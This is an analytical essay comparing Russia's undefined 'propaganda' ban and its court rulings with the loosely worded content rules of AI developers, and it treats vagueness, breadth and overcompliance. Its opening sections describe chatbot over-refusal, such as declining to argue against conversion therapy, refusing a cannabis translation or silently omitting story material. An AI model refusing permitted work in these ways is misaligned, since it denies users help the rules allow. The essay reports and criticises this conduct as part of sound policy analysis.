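# Vague "Propaganda" Bans and AI Content Rules: How Undefined Wording Leads to Overcompliance

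## What are vague "propaganda" bans, and why compare them with rules for AI?

A "propaganda" ban is a law against spreading information that shows some subject in a favourable or interesting light. Russia has had a national ban since 2013. Article 6.21 of its Code of Administrative Offences forbids "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations", which in effect means same-sex relations. This includes information that "raises interest in" such relations, but the legislature did not define that phrase, so people who publish, sell or broadcast have to work out its meaning for themselves. Companies that run AI systems also have content rules, many of them built on similar verbs, such as "promote", "glorify" and "encourage". These rules affect what a chatbot will write and what an automated filter will let through. The two are compared because loose wording may do the same damage in both, with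 chatbots refusing harmless requests for much the same reason that a nervous shop clears its shelves.

Suppose a bookseller receives a new novel in which two men fall in love. The book contains no sex and no argument about anyone's rights, but the bookseller still has to judge whether it raises interest in the forbidden subject. It will surely leave some readers more interested than they were, but so could a tragedy, a sermon or a police report. The bookseller can sell the novel or send it back. *Russia* (2013), an analysis of the original bill by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, lists penalties that include a heavy fine and suspension of business for up to ninety days.

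Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story whose narrator has anorexia and does not want to get better. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation" but do not define "promotion". A story that makes the narrator's reasoning vivid might count, and so might one that leaves the reasoning out and makes the illness look serene. The model still has to write the story or decline, and a filter behind it has to pass the text or block it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, has a similar clause with examples, including requests for methods of purging. The examples settle the clear cases but not whether this story is allowed.

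### Vague rules and broad rules

A vague rule has wording that leaves unclear which cases it covers. A broad rule covers a great deal, including harmless material, whether or not its wording is clear. People often confuse the two, partly because the worst rules are both vague and broad. American courts have had to distinguish them, and the distinction is also useful outside American law, even though the First Amendment doesn't bind a Russian bookshop or a company writing its own policy.

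In 1969 police arrested Richard Grayned at a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois. One of his convictions was under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, which he challenged as both vague and overbroad. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the two objections separately and rejected both. It noted that a clear law can still be overbroad if it prohibits conduct that the Constitution protects.

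"Noise" and "diversion" are loose words on their own, but the justices held that the surrounding requirements narrowed them: the noise had to be incompatible with normal school activity, it had to cause the disruption, and the person had to make it wilfully. The justices were more troubled by "tends to disturb", and relied on the narrow reading that Illinois courts had given a similar phrase in a Chicago ordinance. So whether a rule is vague depends on its wording and on the definitions, examples and rulings that come with it. Vagueness is also a matter of degree, since no rule in ordinary words decides every case. A year earlier, in *Coates v. Cincinnati*, the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a ban on groups behaving in a way "annoying" to passers-by on the pavement. Because what annoys one person may not annoy another, the justices concluded that the ordinance contained no standard of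 conduct at all, rather than an imprecise one.

Four invented rules about alcohol show how the two properties come apart.

| Invented rule | Vague? | Broad? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not print the price of vodka on a poster within 100 metres of a school. | No | No | A tape measure settles most disputes, and very little falls under the rule. |
| Do not print the words "wine", "beer" or "vodka". | No | Yes | Anyone can apply it, and it catches cookery books, medical leaflets and a great many novels. |
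| On a vodka label, do not make drinking look glamorous. | Yes | No | Nobody can be sure what counts as glamorous, but only label designers need to worry. |
| Do not publish anything that raises interest in alcohol. | Yes | Yes | The reach is enormous on most readings, and nobody knows which reading is right. |

Real rules fit these categories less neatly. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts", which is fairly clear but very broad for a romance novelist. A chatbot that declines to write a love scene is following the rule. To help the novelist, the company would have to permit more, not write a longer definition. A definition or a few worked examples might be enough to fix a vague rule.

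The two faults reinforce each other. A vague rule has no clear limit, so an anxious reader or a zealous official can apply it very broadly. ARTICLE 19 called the Russian definitions "too vague and overly broad", arguing in part that because the terms are unclear, the ban could cover any information about sexual orientation that the state considers out of line with tradition. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), who reviewed the policies behind six chatbots for the organisation The Future of Free Speech, make separate complaints about unclear terms and about restrictions that go further than any legitimate interest would justify.

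### Chilling effects, refusals and false positives

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear punishment. The justices in Grayned's case, quoting earlier judgments, wrote that uncertain meanings lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear boundaries would. Overcompliance means giving up more than a rule requires in order to avoid penalty or blame. The bookseller who returns the novel overcomplies if the law, properly read, allowed its sale. A company can also overcomply by writing its own policy more strictly than the law demands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That goal gives the company a motive for caution, but it doesn't show that the company overcomplies.

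Both terms describe people or firms with something to lose. A language model pays no fines, so it seems better to describe its behaviour in words that don't imply a motive. A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, either openly or by withholding the substance, such as by leaving material out of a story without saying so. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request that the developer's rules permit.

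Developers recognise the fault. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should act and why, warn against turning down reasonable requests because of far-fetched harms, and against judging a request by its surface features. The Model Spec contains sample answers that OpenAI marks as violations, and several are simply needless refusals. In one, the model declines to write a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. In another it declines to translate into German a question about whether cannabis is legal. (Askell and colleagues also use the word "overcompliant", but of a model too ready to obey its users, which is nearly the opposite of the bookseller's overcompliance.)

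A false positive is a permitted item that a human or automated moderator marks as forbidden. If the rules allow the anorexia story but the filter behind the chatbot blocks it, that is a false positive, though to the user it may look just like a refusal by the model. "Over-refusal" and "false positive" both mean that the user did not get material the rules allowed, whatever the cause.

### From a rule to an answer

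The bookseller reads the law and makes a decision, but several more stages separate a law from a chatbot's answer, involving different readers and often different texts.

Where there is a law, company lawyers and policy staff start with it, and its wording matters to them much as it matters to the bookseller. Companies also choose to restrict material that the law allows.

The usage policy comes next. It is a company's published rules on what users and business customers may use its AI system to produce, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to cut off those who break it. Even if the model never receives the policy's text, vague wording can deter users from making a request at all, and it leaves more to the discretion of the staff who enforce the policy.

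A behaviour specification is a developer's document stating how its model should act and why, for use in training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are both examples. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) names humans as the Model Spec's primary audience, whereas Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Claude.

At this stage, a developer may add detail to a bare phrase from its usage policy. OpenAI's usage policies cover "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" in a single line. In the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids" extremist agendas that promote violence, permits factual and critical discussion in news, history and education, and adds sample answers that show what is and isn't acceptable. For example, a model may give a neutral account of Islamic State but may not write a recruiting pamphlet, even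 with a disclaimer on top. Other developers may want less detail. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, arguing that rules fail to anticipate every situation, and they accept some loss of predictability. Wording matters at this stage, and OpenAI lists ambiguities that reasonable people read differently among its usual reasons for revising the Model Spec.

Training then turns the text into behaviour. Roughly, developers collect sample requests with good answers, people or other models score the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wording matters to both the samples and the scoring, since two graders who understand "promotes" differently will reward different answers. But some of the mismatch between the text and the model's behaviour has nothing to do with wording. Training can lag behind the text, as OpenAI concedes, and it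 can never cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then respond badly to requests unlike those it met in training.

Companies filter what goes into a trained model and what comes out. Some filters are AI moderators that receive a written policy along with each item, so the policy's wording directly affects their decisions. Others are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples, and the wording affects them only through whoever labelled the examples. A classifier usually blocks anything that scores above a threshold, which a company can lower without changing any written rule. A filter can therefore block content that the policy allows, and Anthropic tells its users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the Usage Policy.

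In the final stage, the model produces an answer based on its training and the text it is given, which consists of the user's request and often instructions from the developer or from a business that has built a product on the model. If the business writes "avoid anything inappropriate" into its instructions, the model must apply a vague rule at this stage without worked examples to clarify it. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell which stage caused it.

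### Three claims and the evidence they need

The charge that loosely worded rules make AI systems suppress legitimate material packs three claims together:

1. AI content rules are vague.
2. AI systems suppress legitimate material.
3. The vagueness causes the suppression.

Someone could establish the first two beyond doubt and still have no case for the third.

Showing that rules are vague requires reading them with their definitions and examples, as the justices read Rockford's ordinance. Ideally, several competent people would then apply them to the same cases to see how often they disagree. OpenAI uses a similar standard when drafting its own rules. If one reader writes an answer to a realistic prompt, a second reader should be able to tell which side of the rule it falls on, except in marginal cases. But outsiders can read only part of the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec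 does not record every internal policy distinction, so a phrase that looks vague from outside may be quite precise to the people who apply it. The published wording would still be a problem for users, but it would not explain why a model refuses.

To measure suppression, a researcher gives AI systems a set of requests judged legitimate in advance and counts the refusals and watered-down answers. The count depends on the standard used to judge legitimacy. If the standard is the developer's own rules, only over-refusals count, meaning refusals those rules don't require. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses this standard for a wider purpose, testing how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt use international human rights standards. Refusals that a broad company rule plainly requires may then count too, and the total could be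 much higher. With either standard, the researcher also has to report how much harmful material the same system lets through, because a system that never refuses anything has no over-refusals.

Causation is the hardest of the three to show. A company may have both a vague policy and a chatbot that refuses too much, without the policy having caused the refusals. A broad rule would suppress legitimate material even if it were precisely worded, and so would a low filter threshold or clumsy training. Askell and colleagues worry even about a perfectly clear rule. They suggest that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up might pick up a general habit of protecting itself at the expense of the person asking.

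Better evidence would come from an experiment that changes only the rule's wording and keeps the model, material and threshold the same. But rewriting a vague rule in more detail often changes what it covers too, for example by adding exceptions for history or medicine. If the model then blocks less, the reason may be that the rule covers less rather than that it is clearer. A fair test has to make the rule clearer without narrowing it, or at least measure the effects of the two changes separately.

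## What does the Russian law forbid, and how do courts read its undefined words?

Article 6.21 bans "propaganda" and lists four acts, any one of which is enough to violate it. In the English text used in the European Court of Human Rights' *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), these are spreading information aimed at creating a "non-traditional sexual orientation", promoting the "attractiveness" of non-traditional relationships, giving "a distorted image" of the "social equivalence" of traditional and non-traditional relationships, and "imposing information" that arouses interest in non-traditional relationships. The list dates from 2013, when the law protected only minors, and most of it is still in force.

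The Russian word translated as "orientation" is closer to "attitudes". The Strasbourg court's translators later used "mindset", and the version in Xtra's *Section 6.21. Promotion of non-traditional sexual relations among minors* has the puzzling "non-traditional sexual facilities". The choice matters because an orientation concerns whom a person desires, while an attitude may be only the opinion that there is nothing wrong with non-traditional relations.

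### Four clauses and one website

The early prosecution of Ms Klimova, a journalist, shows what each clause leaves open. She ran Children-404, an online support project for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender teenagers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Klimova and Others v. Russia* (2025) sets out the facts. The media regulator, Roskomnadzor, charged her in November 2014 after more than 130 complaints. The material at issue included a girl's letter about her first date with another girl, and comments advising a gay teenager to ignore a mother's scolding. A justice of the peace fined Klimova 50,000 roubles, about 757 euros at the time.

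The clause about attitudes depends on the word "aimed", and the legislature did not explain how to establish an aim. Klimova said she had meant to give troubled teenagers psychological support. The justice of the peace inferred the aim from the likely effect, reasoning that because the letters could give children the idea that it was good to be gay, they were aimed at doing so. On that reasoning the word "aimed" hardly limits the clause, since almost any sympathetic text could give somebody that idea.

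The article does not specify what "attractiveness" should be compared with. A psychologist commissioned by the complainants thought that the posts made gay people attractive by describing them as "normal, intelligent and educated people". Specialists for the defence replied that the letters dealt with intolerance and discrimination and did not suggest that gay relationships were better than others. The psychologist took "attractive" to mean something like "not repellent", while the defence specialists took it to mean "preferable". The article's wording allows either reading.

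The clause on "social equivalence" can be read in two ways. It might forbid only false pictures of how Russian society regards gay couples, in which case an author could safely report that most Russians disapprove of them. Or it might forbid any suggestion that gay and straight relationships have equal worth. Russia's Constitutional Court made the clause less clear in 2014, when it wrote that the Constitution guarantees equal rights regardless of orientation but does not ensure equal regard in public opinion. A leaflet about equal rights could therefore describe the Constitution correctly and still break Article 6.21. The European Court of Human Rights adopted the wider reading, which would make the rule clear but extremely broad, and concluded that the article declares same-sex relationships inferior.

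The last clause requires information that arouses interest and somebody who imposes it. "Imposing" suggests an unwilling audience, so a bookshop where customers choose their own novels should fall outside the clause. But not every court has looked for an unwilling audience. *Judicial harassment against LGBT+ under the 'propaganda' law in Russia*, a 2024 study by two Russian human rights organisations, Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation, quotes a Krasnodar ruling on an advertisement for sexual services. In the quoted passage, the judge relied on the website being free to enter and on the advertisement's power to interest adolescents, and did not mention anyone imposing it on a visitor.

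Courts can read even "non-traditional" broadly. The Russian government told the Strasbourg judges that lawyers generally understood the word to mean "homosexual". But *Gay until proven otherwise*, from Meduza, a Russian news outlet that the authorities have outlawed, describes a 200,000-rouble fine for the manager of a comics site over a Japanese series about a girl's romance with a mythical snake. The court agreed with prosecutors that the relationship was non-traditional, a reading consistent with the word's ordinary meaning.

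Klimova submitted four expert reports in response to the prosecution's one. The appeal court said that hers simply showed "different opinions in society" about what amounts to promotion. Such disagreement is a sign of vague wording, but the court treated it as a reason to set the reports aside. In separate proceedings to block the Children-404 website, Klimova asked the prosecutor which information promoted homosexuality, and the prosecutor replied that all of it did.

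### From minors to everyone

The first bans were regional. In 2006, Ryazan's legislators prohibited public actions "aimed at promoting homosexuality" among minors, and other regions copied the ban. The federal parliament followed with Article 6.21 in June 2013. Under it, an individual who spread propaganda among minors faced a fine of 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, and a company faced a fine of up to a million.

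In December 2022 parliament extended the ban from propaganda among minors to propaganda among people of any age, so the same four clauses also applied to novels for adults. It also added "preferences" and gender change to the forbidden subjects.

The same amendments created Article 6.21.2, which punishes "demonstrating" to minors non-traditional relations or preferences, or information that might make them want to change gender, even if nothing is promoted. *Prohibition of gender transition propaganda in Russian legislation* (Komkova and Toguzaeva, 2025) distinguishes the two offences by purpose. Propaganda has to impose or shape an idea, while Article 6.21.2 also covers bare descriptions and images. The law as written therefore allows a neutral documentary on these subjects to be shown to adults but not to children. People who post online can rarely keep the two audiences apart, and Citizens'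 Watch and Sphere Foundation conclude that neutral posts on social networks are in effect banned as well.

Restrictions became much harsher on 30 November 2023, when the Supreme Court granted a Justice Ministry claim and declared the "international LGBT public movement" extremist, although no such organisation exists. According to Meduza's *‘What even is propaganda?’*, a conviction for extremism can bring up to twelve years in prison, and police also use a lesser offence of displaying extremist symbols, which include the rainbow flag. The boundary between propaganda and extremism is also unclear. Katya Dikovskaya, who runs the Sphere Foundation's legal assistance programme, told Meduza that expert reviews in these cases have kept the same content but changed the conclusion from "propaganda" to "extremism".

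Parliament widened Article 6.21 again in November 2024, adding the refusal to have children to the forbidden subjects (Memorial Centre, *The State Duma passed a law banning childlessness propaganda*, 2024).

Fines have grown fastest for individuals. According to Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation, they start at 50,000 roubles for a person and 800,000 for a company, and rise to 400,000 and 5 million for propaganda among minors in the media or online. Foreigners also face deportation. Meduza gives maximum fines twice as high, at 800,000 roubles for a person and 10 million for a company. Those figures probably belong to a neighbouring legal provision on "propaganda of paedophilia". A Moscow court fined the streaming service Kinopoisk 7 million roubles under that provision in 2024, which is more than the 5 million maximum given by Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation.

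### The exemption for neutral information

Russia's senior courts have a plausible answer to the charge of vagueness. In a 2012 case about a regional ban in St Petersburg, the Supreme Court held that people remained free to give and receive "information of a general, neutral content" and to hold open debates about the status of sexual minorities, as long as they did not impose their outlook on children.

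The Constitutional Court reviewed the federal article in September 2014 after three people challenged it. They included Nikolai Alexeyev and Yaroslav Yevtushenko, who had received the first fines under the article for picketing with a sign that said people are born gay. The judges upheld the article with conditions. They defined propaganda as the purposeful and uncontrolled spreading of information capable of harming health or moral development. Information in a "neutral (educational, artistic, historical) context" fell outside the ban if it did not try to create a preference for a non-traditional identity. Courts could punish only people who acted intentionally and either targeted minors or were fully aware that minors might be in the audience.

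Judges also upheld the loose phrase "tends to disturb" in Rockford's noise ordinance by reading it narrowly. If lower Russian courts had applied the conditions strictly, a publisher could have asked two fairly answerable questions about a manuscript: whether it was a work of education, art or history, and whether it was trying to win anyone over.

The judges also weakened the conditions they had set. They warned that what a person considers plain information "may, in a specific situation, resemble activism". They accepted that nobody had proved the supposed effect on children beyond doubt, but still allowed the legislature to presume a threat. A cautious publisher therefore has to try to avoid information "capable of harming" its readers without being told what the harm is.

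Lower courts have often treated the meaning of "propaganda" as common knowledge. A St Petersburg court held in 2023 that the term has "a settled and generally accepted meaning". When defendants have objected that the law doesn't define the term, the Supreme Court has pointed to other articles that use it, such as those on drugs and Nazi symbols. Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation note that those articles don't define it either.

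The ordinary meaning of "propaganda" is very wide, although relying on it is reasonable, since no legislature defines every word it uses. The Russian government gave the European Court of Human Rights its own definition, centred on "inducing others to subscribe to particular sets of values", which would also cover sermons and election posters. This definition is little help with the material that most needs one, such as a love story whose author isn't urging anything on anybody.

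The Constitutional Court centered its reading of the article on children, who it thought could not judge information critically. Since 2022, courts have continued to quote that reading in cases about adults, without explaining what adults need protection from.

### Venice and Strasbourg

The senior courts' interpretation has not persuaded European bodies. In June 2013, days before the federal article became law, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, published an opinion on bans on "propaganda of homosexuality". It examined the regional bans and an earlier federal draft, so it did not assess the four clauses. It concluded that "propaganda" and "promotion" were too ambiguous for a citizen to reasonably foresee the consequences of an act, even with legal advice, and that Russian judges had not resolved the ambiguity through consistent interpretation.

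The commission's best evidence was that two courts ruled differently on the same words. In March 2012 a court in Arkhangelsk upheld the conviction of a demonstrator whose poster said that there are as many gay people among children as among adults. Seven weeks later a court in Kostroma acquitted another demonstrator who had displayed the same statement. The comparison is imperfect because the two regions had separate laws, but both laws banned the same thing in similar terms.

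In *Bayev*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated three activists' freedom of expression and discriminated against them. The activists had received fines under regional laws for banners with messages such as "Homosexuality is normal". The judges described the laws' terminology as vague and open to abuse, but they called the quality of the wording "secondary" to whether such laws were necessary at all. They found no convincing reason for the laws, so a clearly worded ban on the same speech would also have been a violation.

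In the judgment, the judges doubted that anyone could satisfy the exemption for neutral information, since an audience may take a statement as favourable simply because it contains nothing negative. Russian courts had already treated the statement that homosexuality is not a perversion as promotion. If denying an insult counts as promotion, a speaker who wants to be safe has to express some disapproval, which leaves no room for the neutral position that the Constitutional Court described.

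The Russian judge, Dmitry Dedov, dissented. According to the summary in CRIN's *Bayev and Others v. Russia*, he thought the majority should have weighed the activists' freedom of expression against children's private life and parents' right to educate children according to their convictions. This argument defends the ban's purpose but would not help a bookseller work out what the ban covers.

In 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the Klimova case, which joined the complaints of six people. Two of them had run online groups and were convicted over posts that other users had written and nobody had checked beforehand. The court held that these convictions rested on an "expansive and unforeseeable" reading of Russian law, and so were not "in accordance with the law". It also rejected the ban's central idea, that the state may keep children from information presenting same-sex and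 different-sex relationships as essentially equivalent.

### Criteria that added detail

In February 2023 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, approved criteria for deciding which web pages to put on the national blocking register, but the added detail did not resolve the law's vagueness. In the passage that Citizens’ Watch and Sphere Foundation quote, information meant to persuade people that non-traditional relations are attractive includes "forming a positive image" of those involved "due to their non-traditional sexual preferences" and "expressing positive evaluation or approval" of such relations.

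This passage makes the rule somewhat clearer by broadening it. A reviewer who writes that two fictional men are good for each other has expressed a positive evaluation. A novel with a likeable gay hero is probably at risk too, although the words "due to" might exempt it if the hero is likeable for other reasons. The Constitutional Court had asked whether a text was meant to create a preference, but under the criteria approval is enough, even if the text isn't meant to recruit anybody.

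Roskomnadzor's instructions to streaming services were less specific. It told companies to consider scenes "depicting LGBT" when choosing age ratings, change their libraries accordingly, and find and remove all LGBT propaganda themselves. The companies had to interpret these instructions on their own and could lose a great deal if they got it wrong.

Two years after the criteria appeared, Komkova and Toguzaeva, legal scholars at Saratov State University, were still calling for criteria. Both support the ban on propaganda of gender transition, so they have no reason to exaggerate its faults. They find "gender transition" so loosely defined that officials could rely on their personal views. They think current legislation would probably cover magazine pictures of male models in make-up, male singers in stage make-up, and a news-like post reporting without comment that someone has changed gender.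 They also worry about nursery-school shows in which a male teacher dresses as a woman.

### Sixty-four decisions

The fullest account of how judges use the two articles comes from the study by Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation. They collected 64 final decisions from 5 December 2022 to 31 March 2024 through news outlets, monitoring groups and court websites, though a few rulings they cite are earlier. Forty-seven fell under Article 6.21 and seventeen under Article 6.21.2. Seventeen cases concerned social media posts, another seventeen concerned films or videos on streaming services and television channels, and two concerned private correspondence.

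The sample is not random. The researchers found another 51 cases whose decisions the courts had not published by the cut-off date, and clerks had deleted fines, film titles and even dates from some of the available decisions. The study is therefore a better guide to how judges reason than to how often they convict.

Judges did not require proof of harm. When the defence asked how many minors had watched certain films, a Moscow court said the number did not matter because the offence was "formal", meaning that the act is enough without any consequence. A court in Crimea reasoned the same way. Traffic and licensing offences also work this way without much trouble, since a driver can check a speedometer to see whether he is speeding. Under the propaganda law, a harm requirement might have helped publishers tell which books could break the law.

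Judges often explained very little. In five cases about transgender people who had advertised sexual services, they did not say what the propaganda consisted of. In Krasnodar Territory, an appeal judge agreed that a photograph of two men kissing was enough by itself to prove propaganda. That offence is harder to prove than "demonstrating" under Article 6.21.2, which might well have covered the photograph if minors could see it.

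The choice between the two articles looks haphazard. Roskomnadzor usually prosecutes streaming services under Article 6.21.2, for showing forbidden material to minors, but it brought two such cases as propaganda under Article 6.21. One concerned a pop video by Sergey Lazarev in which the court noticed two women's hands with wedding rings. Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation could find no difference between the acts punished under each article, and thought that the charge depended on the official who drew it up. Article 6.21 is supposed to require an intention to shape opinion, but that requirement protects no one if an official can charge the same screening under either article.

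Expert evidence might have supplied a standard, but of the expert reports that judges referred to in 18 cases, at most two seem to have met the legal requirements for a forensic examination. The rest were "express expert opinions" or something similar, which courts admitted as ordinary documents. The researchers could identify the institution responsible in nine cases. In five it was a state enterprise belonging to Roskomnadzor, the agency that had brought the charges, and in two it was the Interior Ministry's own forensic centre. A St Petersburg court refused to order a proper examination of the Lazarev video, saying that propaganda is a legal question for the judge. That view of the law is defensible, but the court had accepted the prosecution's express opinions.

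Appeal courts overturned the earlier ruling in four of the 34 appeal decisions the researchers studied, and none of those four reversals narrowed the meaning of "propaganda". In two of them, the lower court had found no propaganda or no offence. In the other two, the police had failed to notify the accused properly or to prove who had posted an advertisement.

Judges were sometimes lenient. They sent back defective paperwork in four cases, and they usually imposed the minimum fine, or less for small firms and for people who admitted guilt and deleted the material. Defendants could therefore make a fair guess at the fine, even though they could seldom predict what counted as propaganda.

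### A film and a pigeon

Two of the decisions show the reasoning in more detail. The first concerned *Game of Keys*, a feature film on a streaming service. Roskomnadzor charged the service with online propaganda under the part of Article 6.21 that applies whether or not minors are involved, and the Moskovsky District Court of St Petersburg heard the case in 2023. (The study dates the ruling to both 18 March and 18 August.) The regulator's representative relied on "the general understanding of the term propaganda". The objection was that the film treated a same-sex relationship as one possible way out of a family crisis.

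In the express opinion, the specialists went further, objecting that the theme was more than incidental and that the film romanticised it. They also objected that the gay characters live ordinary lives and are successful enough to serve as role models. Viewers, they said, might conclude that society accepts such relationships, or even that they are equivalent to the union of a man and a woman. The objection to the romance relates to the statute's term "attractiveness", and the objection to the ordinary lives relates to "social equivalence".

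The defence argued that the law did not define propaganda. The judge relied on the word's settled meaning and agreed with the regulator. This seems to leave little room for the exemption for art. A film-maker could leave out romance, but to avoid showing the characters' relationships as ordinary, they would have to make them visibly abnormal. Failing to show disapproval was enough for an offence, as the Strasbourg judges had predicted six years earlier.

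The second case concerned a children's book about a pigeon called Gennady, from Eksmo, Russia's largest publisher. A woman who had borrowed it from a library for her daughter found references to gay people in it. The leadership of the State Duma's committee on information policy complained to the police, and the authorities charged Eksmo with propaganda among adults.

Eksmo's lawyers asked for an expert examination under the law that protects children from harmful information. The Moscow City Court ruled on appeal in February 2024 that this was unnecessary because the case did not concern the protection of children. It relied instead on a senior expert from the Interior Ministry's forensic centre, who had found that the book presents non-traditional relationships as "normal, usual, accepted, i.e., natural". The expert added that the book does this throughout, "in a disorganized manner".

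The researchers suspect that the defence misunderstood the charge. It may have, but a lawyer could reasonably assume that a case about a picture book about a pigeon concerned children. The case also shows how weak the intention requirement had become. The court found propaganda even though the expert attributed to the book a "tendency" to form a positive attitude and described material scattered through it without any order, which would not normally suggest a purposeful campaign.

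### Cases and fines since 2014

Dikovskaya says the authorities rarely enforced the law before 2022, and the totals from the Supreme Court's Judicial Department support this. The figures for 2023 and 2024 also include the related offences on gender change and paedophilia.

| Year | Cases decided | Fines | Total in roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | – | – |
| 2015 | 12 | – | – |
| 2023 | 186 | 101 | 16.2 million or nearly 26 million |
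| 2024 | 221 | 146 | more than 37 million |

Both totals for 2023 originate from the Judicial Department and cover the same 101 fines. Meduza's *Over 18 months, Russia imposed nearly $277,000 in fines* took the lower total from the state news agency TASS, while a later Meduza article gives the higher one. The lower total is consistent with TASS's figure for the eighteen months to June 2024. The higher one gives an average fine of about 257,000 roubles, close to the 2024 average. Neither looks like a simple misprint, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

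A few large fines also distort the totals. In autumn 2024 a Moscow court fined Kinopoisk 10 million roubles over a single film, Gaspar Noé's *Love*: 7 million for propaganda of paedophilia and 3 million for propaganda of non-traditional relations. If the official total includes both, this film accounts for more than a quarter of that year's fines. Most defendants were individuals. Courts found 108 of them guilty in 2024, along with 18 companies or other organisations and 25 officials.

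Only partial counts are available for 2025. Meduza reported that autumn that the news outlet 7×7 had searched court records from December 2022 onwards and found 405 cases. That is fewer than the official number for 2023 and 2024 alone, even though 7×7 included prosecutions for extremist symbols. 7×7's journalists acknowledge that their search missed some courts, including magistrates' courts.

Court statistics leave out some of the regulator's most powerful measures. In December 2025, Roskomnadzor blocked Roblox, an American gaming platform, citing the propaganda law and "inappropriate content" that could harm children's "spiritual and moral development". ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review of the Human Rights Situation* (2026) lists the block under access to goods and services. The statistics also leave out the books and films that publishers and shops withdrew voluntarily.

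As cases rose from 12 to 221, the ban was extended to adults and the authorities became more eager to use it. The central phrases were just as vague in 2014, when courts heard one case a month, so the wording did not start the campaign, though it did allow it to spread to snakes and pigeons.

### Punishing the law's supporters

In October 2026 the independent outlet Mediazona published five cases of people who had got into legal trouble under these laws without meaning to support gay rights. Meduza's *Russia’s anti-LGBT crackdown is punishing homophobes too* (2026) summarises them. Two people were fined for propaganda, and the other three seem to have broken the ban on extremist symbols.

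The cases about symbols are easier to explain. Vera Makeyeva, a pensioner from Kurgan who had welcomed the 2023 ruling, was fined 1,500 roubles for old reposts of anti-gay material that contained a rainbow flag. Pyotr Voronin, from Pyatigorsk, spent a day in jail for a picture that mocked the presidents of Ukraine and France by placing them next to a swastika and a rainbow flag. A Polish priest in Kirov added the flag to a post criticising an archbishop for supporting gay people. He was fined 1,000 roubles and, as a result, lost his residence permit after 24 years in Russia. These three cases show that the ban is broad more than that it is vague, since even a clear ban on displaying a flag can catch people who hate the flag.

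The propaganda cases are harder to reconcile with the statute. A Moscow resident posted a video called "Nazi Initiation", in which a young man dresses as a skinhead and has sex with two others, and said it was a joke. The court fined him 100,000 roubles. Vladimir Sugakov, a pensioner from the Kemerovo region, received the same fine for several anti-gay posts. One was a slideshow of Pride marches set to a song whose title is prison slang for gay men. The slideshow was clearly not an attempt to make gay relationships attractive or to present them as socially equal. Sugakov said that the video criticised gay people and that neither the police nor the court had looked into it. He decided not to appeal, saying he was not enough of an "idiot" to "take on the system".

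## How much lawful speech has the Russian law suppressed?

By the fullest count, Russian shops and publishers have withdrawn about 600 book titles since 2022. The court findings of propaganda that journalists have described in any detail name about ten. The difference doesn't measure the lawful speech lost, because judges rule only on what somebody has published or sold and never consider a novel that a shop has sent back. Given how judges read Article 6.21, some of the withdrawn books would probably have been ruled propaganda, though others should have been safe on almost any reading.

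### Psychologists and teachers

When the ban covered only speech to minors, it mattered most to people whose jobs involved talking to them. For *No Support* (2018), Human Rights Watch interviewed 56 young LGBT people and 11 mental health providers and social workers between October 2016 and April 2018. It looked for interviewees through Russian LGBT groups, including Children-404, so the professionals probably thought about the law more than the average school psychologist did. They could describe how caution worked in practice, but 11 people are too few to show how common it was.

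One psychologist covered the LGBT books on her office shelf whenever a child came for a consultation. She also told children and parents that she could not distribute propaganda, and asked them to bring any worries to her rather than to the police. Another avoided asking teenagers about their orientation, even when he suspected they were waiting for him to ask. A third, who worked on a helpline, began calls by explaining the law and then kept to "a certain vocabulary".

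Most of this speech was probably lawful. Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation conclude from the Constitutional Court's 2014 ruling that the judges meant to leave work with children on this subject mainly to teachers, doctors and psychologists. A Moscow social worker told Human Rights Watch that the law "isn't applicable to psychological practice, but specialists don't realize this". If that is right, the psychologists were overcomplying. A psychologist in Vladivostok took a similar view of the law and saw no point in choosing different words, but still tried to get parents' written permission.

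The others had reasons for caution besides a misreading of the law. On 10 June 2013, the day before the Duma's vote, the law's author, Yelena Mizulina, told reporters that Children-404 did not count as propaganda, but the authorities later charged its founder, Klimova, three times. Anyone who knew this had good reason to distrust a reassuring interpretation of the law.

Support groups put "18+" labels on their material and turned teenagers away. One young man said that when he needed urgent psychological help at sixteen, every large organisation except Children-404 refused him. The law's vague wording probably matters less here, since an age limit is the obvious way to obey any rule about minors.

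Human Rights Watch did not interview teachers, so its evidence about schools comes from pupils and psychologists. One pupil described a sex education teacher who said that homosexuality exists and is not a disease, and also told the class about the law. Another teacher threatened pupils who were mocking a gay classmate but never mentioned homosexuality, which the boy attributed to the law. Many other teachers insulted gay people freely. Those teachers had nothing favourable to hold back, so the law only partly explains the lack of favourable speech in schools.

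### Films and amateur fiction

Court records show little about what film companies have cut. The film and video cases that Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation studied concerned items the companies had left available. When a service removes a scene in time, there is nothing to prosecute. Roskomnadzor's instructions to the services make such cuts likely, but the prosecutions can't show how many there were.

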